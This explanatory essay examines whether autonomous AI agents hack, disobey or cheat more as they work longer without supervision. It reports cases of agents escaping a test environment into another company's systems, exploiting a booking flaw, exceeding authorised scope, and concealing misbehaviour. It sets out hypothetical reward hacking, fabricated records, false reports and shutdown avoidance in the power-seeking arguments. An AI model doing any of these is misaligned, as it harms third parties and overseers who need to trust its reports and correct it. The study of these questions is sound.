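# Why autonomous AI agents may hack or disobey instructions as they work longer without supervision

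## What autonomous agents are and which behaviours are at issue

An autonomous AI agent is a language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, running inside a program that lets it act on a computer repeatedly until it finishes a task. Unlike a chatbot, which stops after answering a question, an agent can search files, run code, use websites and send messages, with each action depending on the result of the previous one. Software developers and researchers already give agents jobs that would take a skilled person days, often without watching them work.

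Some agents have cheated on those jobs, ignored their users' instructions or entered computer systems without permission. In 2026, agents being tested at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, got out of their test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, according to Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy*. Such cases raise the question of whether agents become more likely to behave this way the longer they work unsupervised, and why. "More likely" can mean several things, and evidence for one is often not evidence for the others.

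### How an agent works

The model at the centre of an agent takes in text and writes more text. A surrounding program, called the harness (or "scaffold"), gives the model its instructions and a list of tools, checks the model's reply for a request to use one of them, carries out that request, and adds the result to the text the model reads next. One action and its result make up a step. One attempt at a task from start to finish is a run, also called a rollout or an episode.

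Suppose a booking website shows the wrong day for some reservations, and a developer asks an agent to fix the fault and get the site's twelve automatic tests to pass. The harness sends this request to the model, which requests a list of the project's files, and the harness returns it. The model requests the file that handles dates, then writes a corrected version, which the harness saves. The model then requests a test run, in which eleven tests pass and one, involving a leap year, fails. The model writes another correction, the harness runs the tests again at its request, and all twelve pass. The model then writes a short account of the repair without requesting another tool, and the harness ends the run. The repair took six steps, and the developer approved none of them individually. A job lasting many hours repeats this loop hundreds or thousands of times.

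The model retains nothing between steps, so at each step the harness has to send it the record of the run so far. That record must fit into the context window, the largest amount of text the model can take in at once. When a long run outgrows the window, the harness drops or summarises older material, and an instruction given in the first minute can be lost. In *The Horizon Gap*, a survey of 1,547 papers on agents for long tasks, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) complain that researchers routinely confuse three things: the number of steps a task needs, the size of the context window, and whether the system retains information from one step or session to another. These vary independently. For example, a harness that summarises heavily can take a model with a small window through a very long task, at some risk of error.

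Chen and colleagues also observe that the harness often limits how long a task an agent can complete, since the same model finishes longer tasks in a better harness. They use "agent" to mean only the model and its prompting, while most people mean the model and harness together. The broader meaning is more useful for asking what the whole system did.

Because an agent's commands have real effects, developers often run it in a sandbox, an isolated computer environment meant to keep its actions from reaching other systems. The sandbox does not change what the agent tries to do, which depends partly on training. After a model has learned from a large body of text, developers put it through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a program or a person scores the attempts, and training makes rewarded behaviour more likely. The method has driven progress in coding and mathematics,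 where a program can check the answer, but is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

### How long agents can work alone

The best-known measurements come from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR pays skilled people to attempt a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and treats the time they need as the length of each task. Agents then attempt the same tasks, six runs apiece. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, the 50% time horizon is the task length at which an agent's predicted chance of success is one half. The prediction comes from a logistic curve. If *t* is the human time for a task, the chance of success is

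*p*(*t*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(*a* − *b* log *t*)))

where METR fits *a* and *b* to the agent's results. The horizon is the value of *t* at which *a* equals *b* log *t*. An 80% horizon works the same way with a stricter bar, so it is shorter.

METR published its newest results, based on an enlarged set of tasks, in November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Citing reporting by The Information, Faisal (2026) writes in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task they can complete doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

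A horizon of a week describes how hard a task is, not how long the agent works on it. METR says that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, largely because they take fewer actions. A better model can also make runs shorter. OpenAI's announcement *GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra took about 40 minutes per task on a test of computer use and scored higher than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, which took about 75. An argument that longer runs bring more trouble therefore needs counts of steps or hours of actual operation, which a chart of horizons doesn't show.

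METR counts a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, so a developer cannot make a long task by stringing short ones together. A long task is more like debugging a complicated system, where each repair exposes a new fault that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier attempts. The 50% success rate is also an average over such tasks. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes, and on tasks of roughly that length it always succeeded at a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

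The highest figures are uncertain. METR (2026) enlarged its set to 228 tasks in January, but only 31 of them took people eight hours or more, and METR later warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), a METR employee, gave the example of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, whose estimate was about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66. The November set adds much longer tasks, but Faisal notes that its human completion times are mostly estimates.

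Outside reanalyses suggest that the trend is more reliable than any single horizon estimate. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% under every variation tried, but that a plausible systematic error in the human completion times would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The statistician Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, shows that equal multiples are not equally hard, since going from three minutes to thirty is much easier for AI than going from thirty minutes to five hours.

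Agents do worse on ordinary work, which is messier than METR's tasks, with their clear instructions and automatic scoring. OpenAI's agents complete 46% of research tasks of two to four hours without human help, according to Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*. That would put the 50% horizon for the company's own work at a few hours, far short of a week. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) uses data that OpenAI and Google published about their internal use to calculate 80% horizons of about 16 and nine minutes. Extrapolating from METR's chart gives horizons 33 and 41 times as long. These ratios are rough because the extrapolations convert scores on a different index into METR's units. An 80% success rate is also a strict standard for real requests, some of which nobody could fulfil. But other evidence also suggests that agents do worse on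 ordinary work. At the research group Epoch AI, Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on the group's own tasks, and none met the standard for an employee.

In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI announced a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Agents often fail at loosely specified tasks that would take a person only an afternoon, and they probably manage these longer ones mostly because someone has specified them closely.

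Misbehaviour also makes the measurement less reliable. In its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) detected more cheating than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same basic harness. The estimated time horizon was 11.3 hours when METR counted cheating attempts as failures, as it normally does, and more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes. Leaving them out gave 71 hours, with a confidence interval of 13 to 11,400 hours. METR did not consider any of these measurements robust.

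### What "hacking" covers

News reports use "hacking" for at least two different behaviours, and often group disobedience and deception with them. The booking website can illustrate all of these.

Reward hacking means earning reward or passing a test in a way its designers did not intend. Here, the agent might write code that gives the right day for the dates in the twelve tests but leaves the fault in place for every other date. All the tests would pass, but customers would still see the wrong day. METR uses "cheating" in a similar sense, to cover exploiting bugs in the test environment or using a strategy that the task rules out to score better.

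Intrusion, the everyday sense of hacking, means gaining access to a computer system without permission. Suppose the agent needs customer records to reproduce the fault, but they are on a server that the developer has not given it access to. If the agent bypasses the server's access controls and copies the records, that is an intrusion, even if the repair that follows is sound. The same actions would not be an intrusion if the agent were working for a security firm and the server belonged to a client who had ordered the test.

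An agent can disobey instructions without breaking into any system. For example, if a developer tells an agent not to change the payment files, and it edits one because that is the quickest fix, it has disobeyed using only the access it already had.

False reports occur when an agent describes its work afterwards. For example, it might write that all twelve tests passed when it never ran them. Agents also make honest mistakes about their work, so a wrong statement alone does not establish a false report. Someone has to check the record of the run and find that it contradicts the statement, for instance because it contains no test results.

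One run can contain several of these behaviours. METR noted both cheating and concealment of misbehaviour among GPT-5.6 Sol's tendencies. Other cases fit none of the definitions neatly. Axios describes an Australian man who asked his AI assistant to get him into a sold-out fitness class. The assistant used a security flaw to reserve places months further ahead than the booking system allowed. Later, when he wanted a better position on a waiting list, it cancelled a stranger's reservation. There was no test to game, and nothing in the account suggests that the man had forbidden what the assistant did. Intrusion is the closest fit, because the assistant took unauthorised actions in another company's system, though the man was a customer there.

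### Agency as a matter of degree

In incidents like this one, Axios observes, "humans defined the objective while the agents improvised the means." Systems that can do this have a good deal of agency. Agency here means the degree to which a system keeps steering towards an outcome, choosing its own means and working round obstacles. A thermostat steers towards a temperature, but its only means is the heater, so it can do nothing if someone unplugs it. A car's navigation system can find a new route after a wrong turn, but only among the roads on its map. An agent that finds a file missing may search for a copy, write a replacement or look for a way to do without it.

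An observer can test for this kind of agency by blocking the route a system is taking and seeing whether it reaches the same outcome by another. People can agree on the result even if they disagree about whether the model wants anything, has experiences or understands what it is doing. In this sense, an agent "tries" to do something when its actions converge on an outcome across a range of obstacles.

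Agency is also separate from misbehaviour. It includes persistence, the tendency to keep trying after failures instead of stopping or asking, which is a large part of what makes agents useful. Axios reports that Anthropic's model Claude made a major advance on a 167-year-old mathematical problem after 650 failed ideas, while its human overseer mostly offered encouragement. The article attributes both this kind of success and the gym booking to a "programmed instinct". How much of the tendency comes from training, the harness or the task is an open question, although that phrase suggests a rule that somebody wrote.

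### Three claims about longer runs

Suppose an agent has a one-in-a-thousand chance of misbehaving at each step, and this chance never changes. About 1% of ten-step runs will then contain misbehaviour, as will 9.5% of hundred-step runs and 63% of thousand-step runs. In general, if the chance per step is *p*, the probability of at least one instance in *n* steps is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. The more-chances claim is that longer runs contain more misbehaviour because they contain more steps, even if no step is riskier than any other.

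The rising-risk claim is that an agent becomes more likely to misbehave at each step as a run continues, so it is more likely to do so at the nine-hundredth step than at the ninth. One proposed reason is goal drift, a gradual departure from the original goal or instructions. The training claim is that training a model for long autonomous work makes it more disposed to misbehave in pursuit of a task. If that is right, the disposition is present before any run begins and could also show up in short tasks.

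Each claim could be true without the others. If every step carries the same one-in-a-thousand risk, however developers trained the model, only the more-chances claim holds. Suppose instead that agents misbehave only in the last few steps before a time limit, in 5% of runs, whether the limit is ten minutes or ten hours. Risk then rises within each run, but long runs are no worse than short ones, and training need not affect the risk. Or suppose that an agent either cheats in its first step or never does, and that models trained for long work cheat in 5% of runs, compared with 1% for other models. Then the training claim is true, but the length of the run makes no difference and the risk falls after the first step. Real agents may well combine all of these patterns, so knowing only that long runs go wrong more often does little to show which claims are true.

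If the rate of cheating per step stayed flat across runs of very different lengths, while the rate per run rose roughly as the formula predicts, that would support the claim that agents cheat more in longer runs because they have more chances to. Researchers should ideally count only the first instance in each run, because an agent that has cheated once may be more likely to cheat again.

The claim that the risk of misbehaviour rises during a run is harder to test, and simply comparing early and late steps is misleading. Runs that reach step 500 disproportionately involve difficult tasks, so misbehaviour may look more common at late steps only because the tasks were harder. A sound experiment would present the same opportunity to misbehave at either step 10 or step 500, assigned at random across runs, while keeping the agent and task the same.

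The ideal test of the training claim would compare two models that differ only in whether they were trained for long tasks, running the same tasks in the same harness. The harness and instructions have to match because METR believes that prompts and the exact wording of a task can change how often a model cheats. OpenAI has published a roughly similar comparison, from a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task will exceed its intended scope. GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards OpenAI uses in its products, went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time, and OpenAI reports 0% for GPT-6 Astra. Changing the model can evidently make a large difference, but this comparison cannot isolate the effect of training for long tasks, because OpenAI credits Astra's result to work on its initial training, reinforcement learning and alignment (the effort to make a model behave as its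 developers intend). The comparison does count against any version of the training claim in which more capable agents must overstep more often.

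## The argument that long tasks call for goal-seeking systems

The idea that training AI for long tasks makes it more likely to overstep predates the agents that now do such tasks. Nate Soares, who leads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, argued for a version of it in *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting* (2023). He was answering people who thought language models had refuted old warnings about goal-seeking machines, because the models of the day could explain a theorem or write a poem without appearing to want anything. Soares replied that these models were also bad at long projects, such as a large piece of engineering. He considered their apparent lack of wants and their weakness at long projects "more-or-less the same fact" and expected them to change together.

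His argument has four premises:

1. Hard long tasks present obstacles that nobody foresaw.
2. Overcoming them reliably takes a system that keeps returning to its target after each one.
3. A system that does this behaves as if it wants the outcome.
4. The outcome it steers towards need not be the one its trainers intended.

Soares uses "wants" to describe only what an observer can see, so wanting in his sense is close to agency. He borrows an example from Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder. Nobody thinks a blender wants to blend apples, but people might if it spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry and filled itself with apples. This kind of wanting comes in degrees, and Soares thinks its link with long tasks is almost true by definition. MIRI likewise calls problem-solving over a long time horizon "essentially the same thing as goal-oriented behavior".

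Soares admits that he offers even less argument for premise 4. His main support is an analogy with evolution, which favoured people who left many descendants. But the people it produced want good meals, warm nights and admiring friends, and they invented contraception. If training works similarly, a model may end up pursuing things that were only correlated with reward. Anyone who then tried to correct the model or shut it down would be an obstacle to getting them.

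### One task with three obstacles

Suppose the owner of the booking website gives an agent a weekend to move ten years of reservations to a new database. On Monday morning, a program will check whether the old and new databases have the same number of records.

On Friday night the export fails because some old records contain impossible dates. A fixed script would stop there, but the agent works out the right dates from old confirmation emails and continues. On Saturday the new database runs out of space, so the agent compresses the scanned documents attached to the reservations. The owner would be pleased with both decisions. On Sunday the agent finds that 4,000 of the reservations are on a partner hotel's server, which rejects its login. It could write to the owner and wait, probably missing the deadline, or it could look for another way into the server, which would be an intrusion.

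A disposition to keep returning to the target gives the agent no reason to treat Sunday's obstacle differently from the earlier two. All three reach the agent as error messages, and on Friday and Saturday the right response was to find a way around them. The agent needs some other reason to treat the rejected login differently, such as caring whether it has the hotel's permission. Without one, it may break into the server even if its goal is exactly what the owner intended.

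Premise 4 implies that an agent can also fail by pursuing the wrong goal. If training rewarded the agent whenever its work passed an automated check, it may be aiming for matching record counts instead of complete records. Inventing 4,000 reservations would then serve its goal as well as finding the real ones. Limiting the agent's means is the remedy for intrusion, but an agent that invents records needs a different goal.

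### Does ability have to bring persistence?

Premise 1 is true of many long tasks but not all. One of Soares's examples was a long series of novels with a lot of foreshadowing. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, replied that a writer can manage this by deciding what will happen, noting it down and planting hints along the way. Few unexpected obstacles arise in that process. The argument therefore applies to tasks full of surprises, such as the database move or the debugging jobs that METR treats as typical long tasks. A task's length alone does little to make the argument apply.

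A critic of premise 2 can object that a system could write out the whole plan at the start. In the comments on Soares's post, one reader imagined an "oracle", a system that only answers questions, describing how to design a fusion power plant, obtain the materials and manage the project. Soares had already replied that a biologist's next experiment depends on the results of the last one, so a complete plan would need a branch for every possible result and would soon be too big to write. The only workable "plan" includes someone who looks at each result and then decides what to do next.

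Another commenter didn't see that as a problem, since one could ask the oracle again after each result. But a harness does this at every step, so the model and harness together keep returning to the target even if the model retains no aim between requests. This exchange doesn't refute Premise 2 as a claim about the whole system, but we can no longer infer from it that the model itself has a lasting aim.

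The AI researcher Richard Ngo argues that even a highly intelligent system will lack agency unless its training selects for it. By agency he means a set of abilities that includes planning, judging actions by their consequences and pursuing the same goal coherently over time. The human visual system, for example, does very sophisticated processing but has hardly any goals. Ngo also cites Moravec's paradox, the observation that skills people find hard are often easy for machines, and vice versa. If scientific reasoning is easier to build than desire, a model could learn to answer questions that no human can answer and still have almost no agency.

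Ngo also gives reasons to expect agentic systems. An agent that trains in an open-ended environment does better if it considers the distant effects of its actions, and competition with other agents adds to this pressure. Companies also have a commercial motive to choose the training methods that produce the most agentic systems, because those systems are the most useful. Ngo was writing in 2020, when the best language models mainly continued text and answered questions. Developers now reward agents for finishing software tasks, which partly supplies the selection he thought necessary. His argument gives good reason to doubt that ability alone would bring agency, but it also gives reason to expect some agency in a model that has learned by completing long jobs.

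### From predicting text to pursuing outcomes

An argument posted on the forum LessWrong in 2026 describes how that selection might work. It starts from pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from text that people have already written. The model sees the first part of a document and predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word. Training adjusts it to increase

Σ log *p*(*x*ₜ | *x*₁, …, *x*ₜ₋₁)

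where *x*ₜ is the token at position *t* and *p* is the probability the model gave it. All the tokens come from the document, so a prediction at position 50 cannot change what stands at position 51. Training therefore never rewards the model for making its own future easier. A model that could gain by seizing more computers, because it would then predict better, gets no push in that direction.

On this account, pretraining produces a simulator, a system that continues a text as its likely author would. A simulator can produce power-hungry behaviour, for example when the text calls for a power-hungry character. But it would be copying a person, and most of the people it learned from do not break into servers to finish their work.

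In reinforcement learning, the model produces the actions itself, and training adjusts it to increase the expected reward, E[*R*], where *R* may depend on the whole run. An action at step 50 changes the situation the model faces at step 51, and training can reinforce the action for that reason. Suppose the model begins a practice version of the database move by collecting every login it can find. This moves no reservations, but if runs that start this way succeed more often, training strengthens the habit. In a one-step task, there are no later steps to prepare for, so training can reinforce an action only for the reward it produces directly.

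In the LessWrong argument, how far the simulator erodes depends on the share of computing power used for reinforcement learning, the length of the tasks, and how much general problem-solving they demand. General problem-solving matters because a habit learned in one narrow game may not carry over to other tasks. Early signs of the change could be mundane, such as an agent that ignores distractions in the middle of a task or starts by securing access to the server it will need.

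The author also allows for a buffer, because pretraining comes first and seems to shape a model more deeply than reinforcement learning does. A model can also usually be decent and solve mathematics problems at the same time, so reward doesn't strongly discourage decency. The author still expects developers to use up this buffer, since whoever trains hardest on long tasks should get the most useful systems.

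Byrnes (2026) makes a similar distinction in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (artificial superintelligence, or AI far more capable than people). He thinks that, in practice, an AI can find the right actions for a difficult task only by imitating skilled humans or by searching for actions that bring about a desired result. He calls the second method consequentialism and considers it ruthless by default. But he believes that today's language models get nearly all their ability from imitation, and he expects the danger to come from a different kind of AI or from language models that someone has substantially modified.

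Byrnes supports this with a thought experiment in which a developer seals millions of language models in a box for the equivalent of thousands of years. He thinks they would not invent new sciences as humanity did, because they would need some way to decide which new ideas to keep, and only a test of consequences would stop errors from piling up. A commenter objected that reinforcement learning already makes up a growing share of language model training, and that a model that begins by imitating people might keep human-like goals as it became more consequentialist. Claude's mathematical advance after hundreds of failed ideas is also some evidence against the view that these models stay close to their training data. But that advance is far smaller than thousands of years of science, and it does not show whether Claude's persistence came from imitation or reinforcement learning.

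Training on outcomes can reinforce preparation and evasion in a way that predicting fixed text cannot, but how much it has done so is an empirical question. Reinforcement learning can also reward an agent for staying within bounds, and OpenAI partly credits it for GPT-6 Astra's restraint. So a larger share of reinforcement learning doesn't necessarily make behaviour worse, because the effect depends on what the reward favours.

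### Whose goal is it, and how long does it last?

The sharpest objections to Soares's post were to premise 3. Christiano accepted that a language model can propose good ways to achieve X and adjust them when something goes wrong. But he pointed out that the same model will propose good ways to achieve Y if a user then asks for Y, because the target comes from the prompt. He argued that warnings about AI depend on people being unable to control what the system wants or to test it. It looked to him like a "sleight of hand" to show that an agent "wants" its task in the weak sense and then conclude that it will undermine its overseers.

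Some commenters replied that one should look at the whole agent. A calculator is a tool, but it can be part of a machine that pursues a goal, and that machine is not a tool. Likewise, a model that only answers requests for the next action can be part of a system that pursues a goal. Christiano's side answered that a company can pursue a ten-year goal with employees who each think no further than the week, and its managers can redirect them.

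Hacking or disobeying during a long task requires much less wanting than the catastrophes Christiano had in mind. An agent that breaks into the hotel's server on Sunday only has to pursue its goal until Monday. The goal can come entirely from the owner's prompt, and the agent can drop it without resistance as soon as the owner gives it another. Christiano's objection is a reason to worry less about an AI with secret plans spanning many tasks. It is a reason to worry less about an intrusion in the middle of one task only if somebody is watching and changes the instructions in time.

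Another objection comes from chess programs, which plan many moves ahead and steer reliably towards checkmate but do nothing to stop a person from overturning the board. They plan only around the opponent's moves, which shows that long-range planning can stay inside a narrow domain. An agent with access to a company's computers has a far wider domain, where it can read about and act on passwords, monitoring and its owner's messages. The chess program's harmlessness is therefore weak evidence that such agents would be harmless, but it suggests that what an agent can observe and affect matters as much as how well it plans.

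Christiano also proposed a different cause. He expects a system that earns high reward in many settings to end up wanting reward, or something that reliably goes with it. That tendency should grow with general competence, not with skill at long tasks in particular, so training on thousands of short tasks could produce much the same disposition. His view and Soares's lead to different predictions about two equally capable models when only one was trained on long tasks, but the participants in the exchange didn't agree on a test. When one commenter predicted that AI would write good long books without any general goal-directedness, another replied that no one yet knew how to measure whether a system was still "tool-like".

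### Instrumental goals

Wanting the database move to succeed could be harmful if it leads an agent to do more than move records. Stephen Omohundro in 2008 and the philosopher Nick Bostrom in 2012 gave a reason to expect this. Things such as resources, access and continued operation help with almost any goal, so an agent may pursue them as instrumental goals, for the sake of something else. An agent moving reservations does better with a spare login and extra storage, and it cannot finish if someone switches it off on Sunday. An agent analysing weather records would benefit from the same things. Bostrom's thesis of instrumental convergence is that agents with very different final goals will tend to pursue the same intermediate ones.

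A spare login is probably more useful to an agent on a longer task. It would help little in a six-step repair, but over a weekend of work it may save the agent from several dead ends. That doesn't mean the agent will try to get one. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher Thorstad (2026) separates two claims that Bostrom conflates: that certain things "would increase the chances" of a goal's success, and that agents will actually pursue them. Money would help Thorstad achieve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law.

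Ngo adds a condition of scale. People usually drop a small goal if it turns out to require something enormous. Someone who wants to put a cup on a table, and discovers that this requires world peace, will conclude that the situation has become absurd and leave the cup where it is. Ngo sees no reason why an AI could not hold its goals in the same way. In the database example, such an agent would treat the rejected login as a sign that the job had changed and that the owner should decide. Training that rewards only finished jobs would give it little practice at this.

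### What the power-seeking theorems prove

In 2021 Alexander Turner and colleagues tried to put instrumental convergence on a mathematical footing. Their model is a world with a finite number of states. Each action takes the agent to another state, and each state carries a reward. A discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much the future counts, so a reward *k* steps away is worth γ^*k* times as much as the same reward now. As Thorstad sets out the definition, the power of a state *s* is

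Power(*s*, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) · E[*V*\*(*s*, γ) − *R*(*s*)]

Here *V*\* is the most that an agent starting from *s* can earn, and *R*(*s*) is the reward for *s*, which the formula subtracts because power concerns future reward. E is an average over the reward functions the agent might have. The fraction in front keeps the result finite. Roughly, a state has power if an agent there could do well whichever reward function it had.

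Turner and colleagues proved that, under "most" reward functions, states with more options have at least as much power as states with fewer, and moving towards more options is optimal. Here "most" means that if you shuffle any set of rewards among the states in every possible way, at least as many shuffles will favour the larger set of options as the smaller one.

For example, suppose an agent can either shut down for good or keep running and settle in one of two other states. There are six ways to assign rewards of 3, 1 and 0 to these three final states. In four of them, the highest reward is in a state the agent can reach only by staying on, so a patient agent would avoid shutdown. If the agent could choose from 99 other states instead of two, and every final state had a different reward, it would avoid shutdown in 99% of the possible assignments.

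The proof assumes that the agent always acts optimally, and it leaves out how the agent came to have its reward function. It also holds for every discount rate, so it gives no reason to think that far-sighted agents seek power more than short-sighted ones. Turner and colleagues did conjecture that agents with γ close to 1 would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others.

Thorstad's strongest criticism is that shuffling rewards reveals little about any real agent. Suppose he values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the numbers would make him prefer to rob her, and adding blackmail and murder to the list would create many more shuffles that favour crime. None of this makes him more likely to commit a crime, because he didn't acquire his values at random while growing up. Training doesn't assign rewards to a model by shuffling either.

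He also shows that the count depends on how the modeller represents the world. His example replaces the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states where the agent counts sheep and can never leave. If Dreamland has enough states, the theorem implies that entering it is optimal under most reward functions. One could then make agents safe by offering them Dreamland. If this seems absurd because a sensible agent would see that the sheep-counting states are all much the same, then the number of states was never a good guide to behaviour. This objection holds against any attempt to use the theorem to predict what agents will do.

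Soares and Tsvi Benson-Tilsen proved an earlier theorem in 2015, which Thorstad (2024) examines in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*. In the theorem, the universe is divided into regions, and an agent moves resources between them to maximise total value. If the agent does not care about a region, and can gain more resources there than it uses to get them and do better elsewhere with the gain, its best strategy includes taking them. If it cares a little about the region, so that nothing happening there can lower the total value by more than *c*, its best strategy still includes taking them once the gain in value elsewhere exceeds *c*.

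The partner hotel's server fits this description well. If the agent's goal gives no weight to the hotel's interests, any net gain is enough reason for it to enter the server. If the goal gives them a little weight, a large enough gain still outweighs them. Thorstad finds this unsurprising, since people grind coffee beans every morning without caring about the beans. He adds that designers choose how much weight each region gets and could make it large, or could forbid certain trades outright. That is a fair reply to a prediction of doom, but it is hard to apply to an agent on a weekend job, because its designers would have to give proper weight to every outside system it might come across.

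Thorstad mainly disputes the idea that AI will seek enough power to disempower humanity permanently, which requires far more than the intrusion on Sunday. He grants that agents may pursue useful means to some degree. His objection that the theorems don't show that AI would cause a catastrophe therefore has little bearing on ordinary misbehaviour. His point about shuffled values applies to both catastrophe and ordinary misbehaviour, and it means that the case for expecting agents to grab access has to rest on how developers train them.

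### Can the goal include its own limits?

Critics of premise 4 mostly accept that trained goals can differ from intended ones, but dispute how large the difference will be. In one experiment, researchers trained a simple agent to open chests with keys. When they put it in a setting with plenty of keys, it collected keys and ignored the chests. Thorstad replies that a language model has learned from text on nearly every subject and could easily explain why this is a mistake. He told GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, then asked whether it would infect everyone with tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

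The exchange shows that the model understood the limit, but limits are easy to respect in conversation. A model's account of what it would do is poor evidence of how it acts when a task is going badly. GPT-5.6 Sol, a much stronger model that can presumably recognise an authorised target, still overstepped in nearly half of OpenAI's tests without safeguards.

Soares's allies think that training cannot precisely determine a model's goals. *Without fundamental advances, misalignment and catastrophe are the default outcomes* points out that trainers reward outward behaviour, and many different goals can produce the same behaviour in training. In the database example, "move the reservations" and "make the counts match" would earn identical rewards until a case arose in which the two goals required different actions.

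In *Take Goodhart Seriously*, Maier, Maier and David (2025) give a more general version of this argument. A trained model never fully satisfies its objective, because it has limited capacity, sees only a sample of situations and stops training before reaching the best solution. The objective also only approximates what the developers want. They infer that any pressure meant to counteract instrumental goals "cannot be reliably specified or implemented". They also appeal to Goodhart's law, under which a measure tends to stop tracking what it was meant to measure once someone optimises for it hard enough, and argue that nobody can tell in advance at what point this will happen. Their argument establishes that some gap will always remain between what developers want and what the model does, but not that the gap is large or that the measure will fail soon, both of which Thorstad doubts.

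Another reply to Soares is that even an agent that stubbornly pursues its goal will respect limits if they are part of that goal. The owner wants the reservations moved using only the access the agent already has. If the agent has taken on that goal, breaking into the hotel's server does not achieve it, just as knocking over the board does not win a game of chess. Persistence would instead lead the agent to look hard for permitted routes, perhaps by asking the hotel for a login or by moving everything else first. Ngo similarly argues that an AI whose goal is to remain subordinate to people might never seek influence, however agentic it was.

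Byrnes doubts that the limit would survive training. He argues that reinforcement learning turns a rule such as "it's bad to lie" into "it's bad to get caught lying", because training can penalize only the lies that someone detects. By the same reasoning, training against intrusions could produce an agent that avoids only the intrusions its graders notice. This problem is serious where graders miss many intrusions, but less so where breaches are easy to detect or where the model had already learned some respect for permission from the text it was trained to imitate. Byrnes himself thinks this imitation is why today's models are not ruthless.

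A goal can thus coherently include a limit, and Soares's four premises allow this, but they imply that developers have to add it. Training on completed tasks selects for getting past obstacles, while a system learns to respect a boundary only if training rewards that separately or if the tendency carries over strongly from human text.

### Which claim the argument supports

If the argument succeeds, it mainly supports the training claim. Training for long, surprising tasks would select for systems that keep returning to a target, and such systems would treat some rules and overseers as obstacles unless something in their goals prevented it. An agent trained on weekend-long jobs should then overstep more often than an otherwise similar model trained only on short ones, even in a ten-minute task with a blocked route. If Christiano is right that general competence is what matters, the two models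 should behave alike.

Premise 1 gives some support to the more-chances claim. A longer job usually contains more obstacles, and at each one the agent may choose a forbidden way around it. If this is right, the number of obstacles should predict forbidden actions better than the number of steps or hours, so a thousand uneventful steps would carry less risk than ten difficult ones.

This argument gives almost no support to the claim that risk rises as an agent works longer without supervision. Soares describes a disposition that stays the same over time, so an agent that would break into the server on Sunday would also have done so on Friday if the login had failed then.

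## How training can reward cheating and persistence

In reinforcement learning, a grader usually checks much less than the developers care about. On a coding task, it may check only whether the final code passes the tests. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes this as compression, because the grader gives the same score to behaviours that a person would judge very differently. This leaves room for reward hacking. For example, a fabricated mathematical proof earns the same reward as a sound one if the grader checks only the final answer.

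### One update, scored by the result

Suppose developers turn the weekend database move into a training task. At the end of each run, a program counts the records in the two databases and gives a reward of 1 if the counts match and 0 if they don't. By mistake, the developers have left the agent no permitted way to reach the partner hotel's 4,000 reservations, so no honest run can succeed. The agent works honestly in its first seven attempts and scores 0 each time. In the eighth, it invents 4,000 reservations, so the counts match and it scores 1.

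Many training methods compare each score with the average for the group, which is 0.125 here. The eighth run scored 0.875 above the average and the others scored 0.125 below it. The update makes the actions in the eighth run more likely and the actions in the other seven less likely. Because the score depends only on the final result, the update makes inventing records more likely along with the careful export work that came before it. If one of the seven honest agents stopped early and told the owner that the hotel's records were missing, the update makes that less likely too.

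A short calculation shows how strong this effect is. Let *p* be the probability that the model cheats on a task, *r*_c the average reward when it cheats, and *r*_h the average reward when it doesn't. The expected reward is

*R* = *p* *r*_c + (1 − *p*) *r*_h

It is easier to follow the log-odds of cheating, θ = log(*p*/(1 − *p*)), because θ can move freely in either direction while *p* stays between 0 and 1. A small change in θ changes *p* by *p*(1 − *p*) times as much, so

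d*R*/dθ = *p*(1 − *p*)(*r*_c − *r*_h)

Training moves θ in proportion to this quantity, which is the push on the log-odds of cheating. The formula is a simplification, because a real model has billions of adjustable numbers and many more than two options. But it shows that training pushes the model toward cheating when cheating gets more reward on average than honest work, and away from it when honest work gets more.

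Suppose the model cheats in 1% of runs. The grader catches 40% of the cheating and gives it no reward, so *r*_c is 0.6. On a solvable version of the task, where honest work succeeds 80% of the time, the push is 0.01 × 0.99 × (0.6 − 0.8), or about −0.002, and cheating becomes rarer. On the impossible version, honest work gets no reward, so the push is 0.01 × 0.99 × 0.6, or about +0.006, which is three times as strong and toward more cheating. If the model has one general tendency to cheat, and the two kinds of task are otherwise alike, cheating will become more common whenever more than a quarter of the tasks are impossible.

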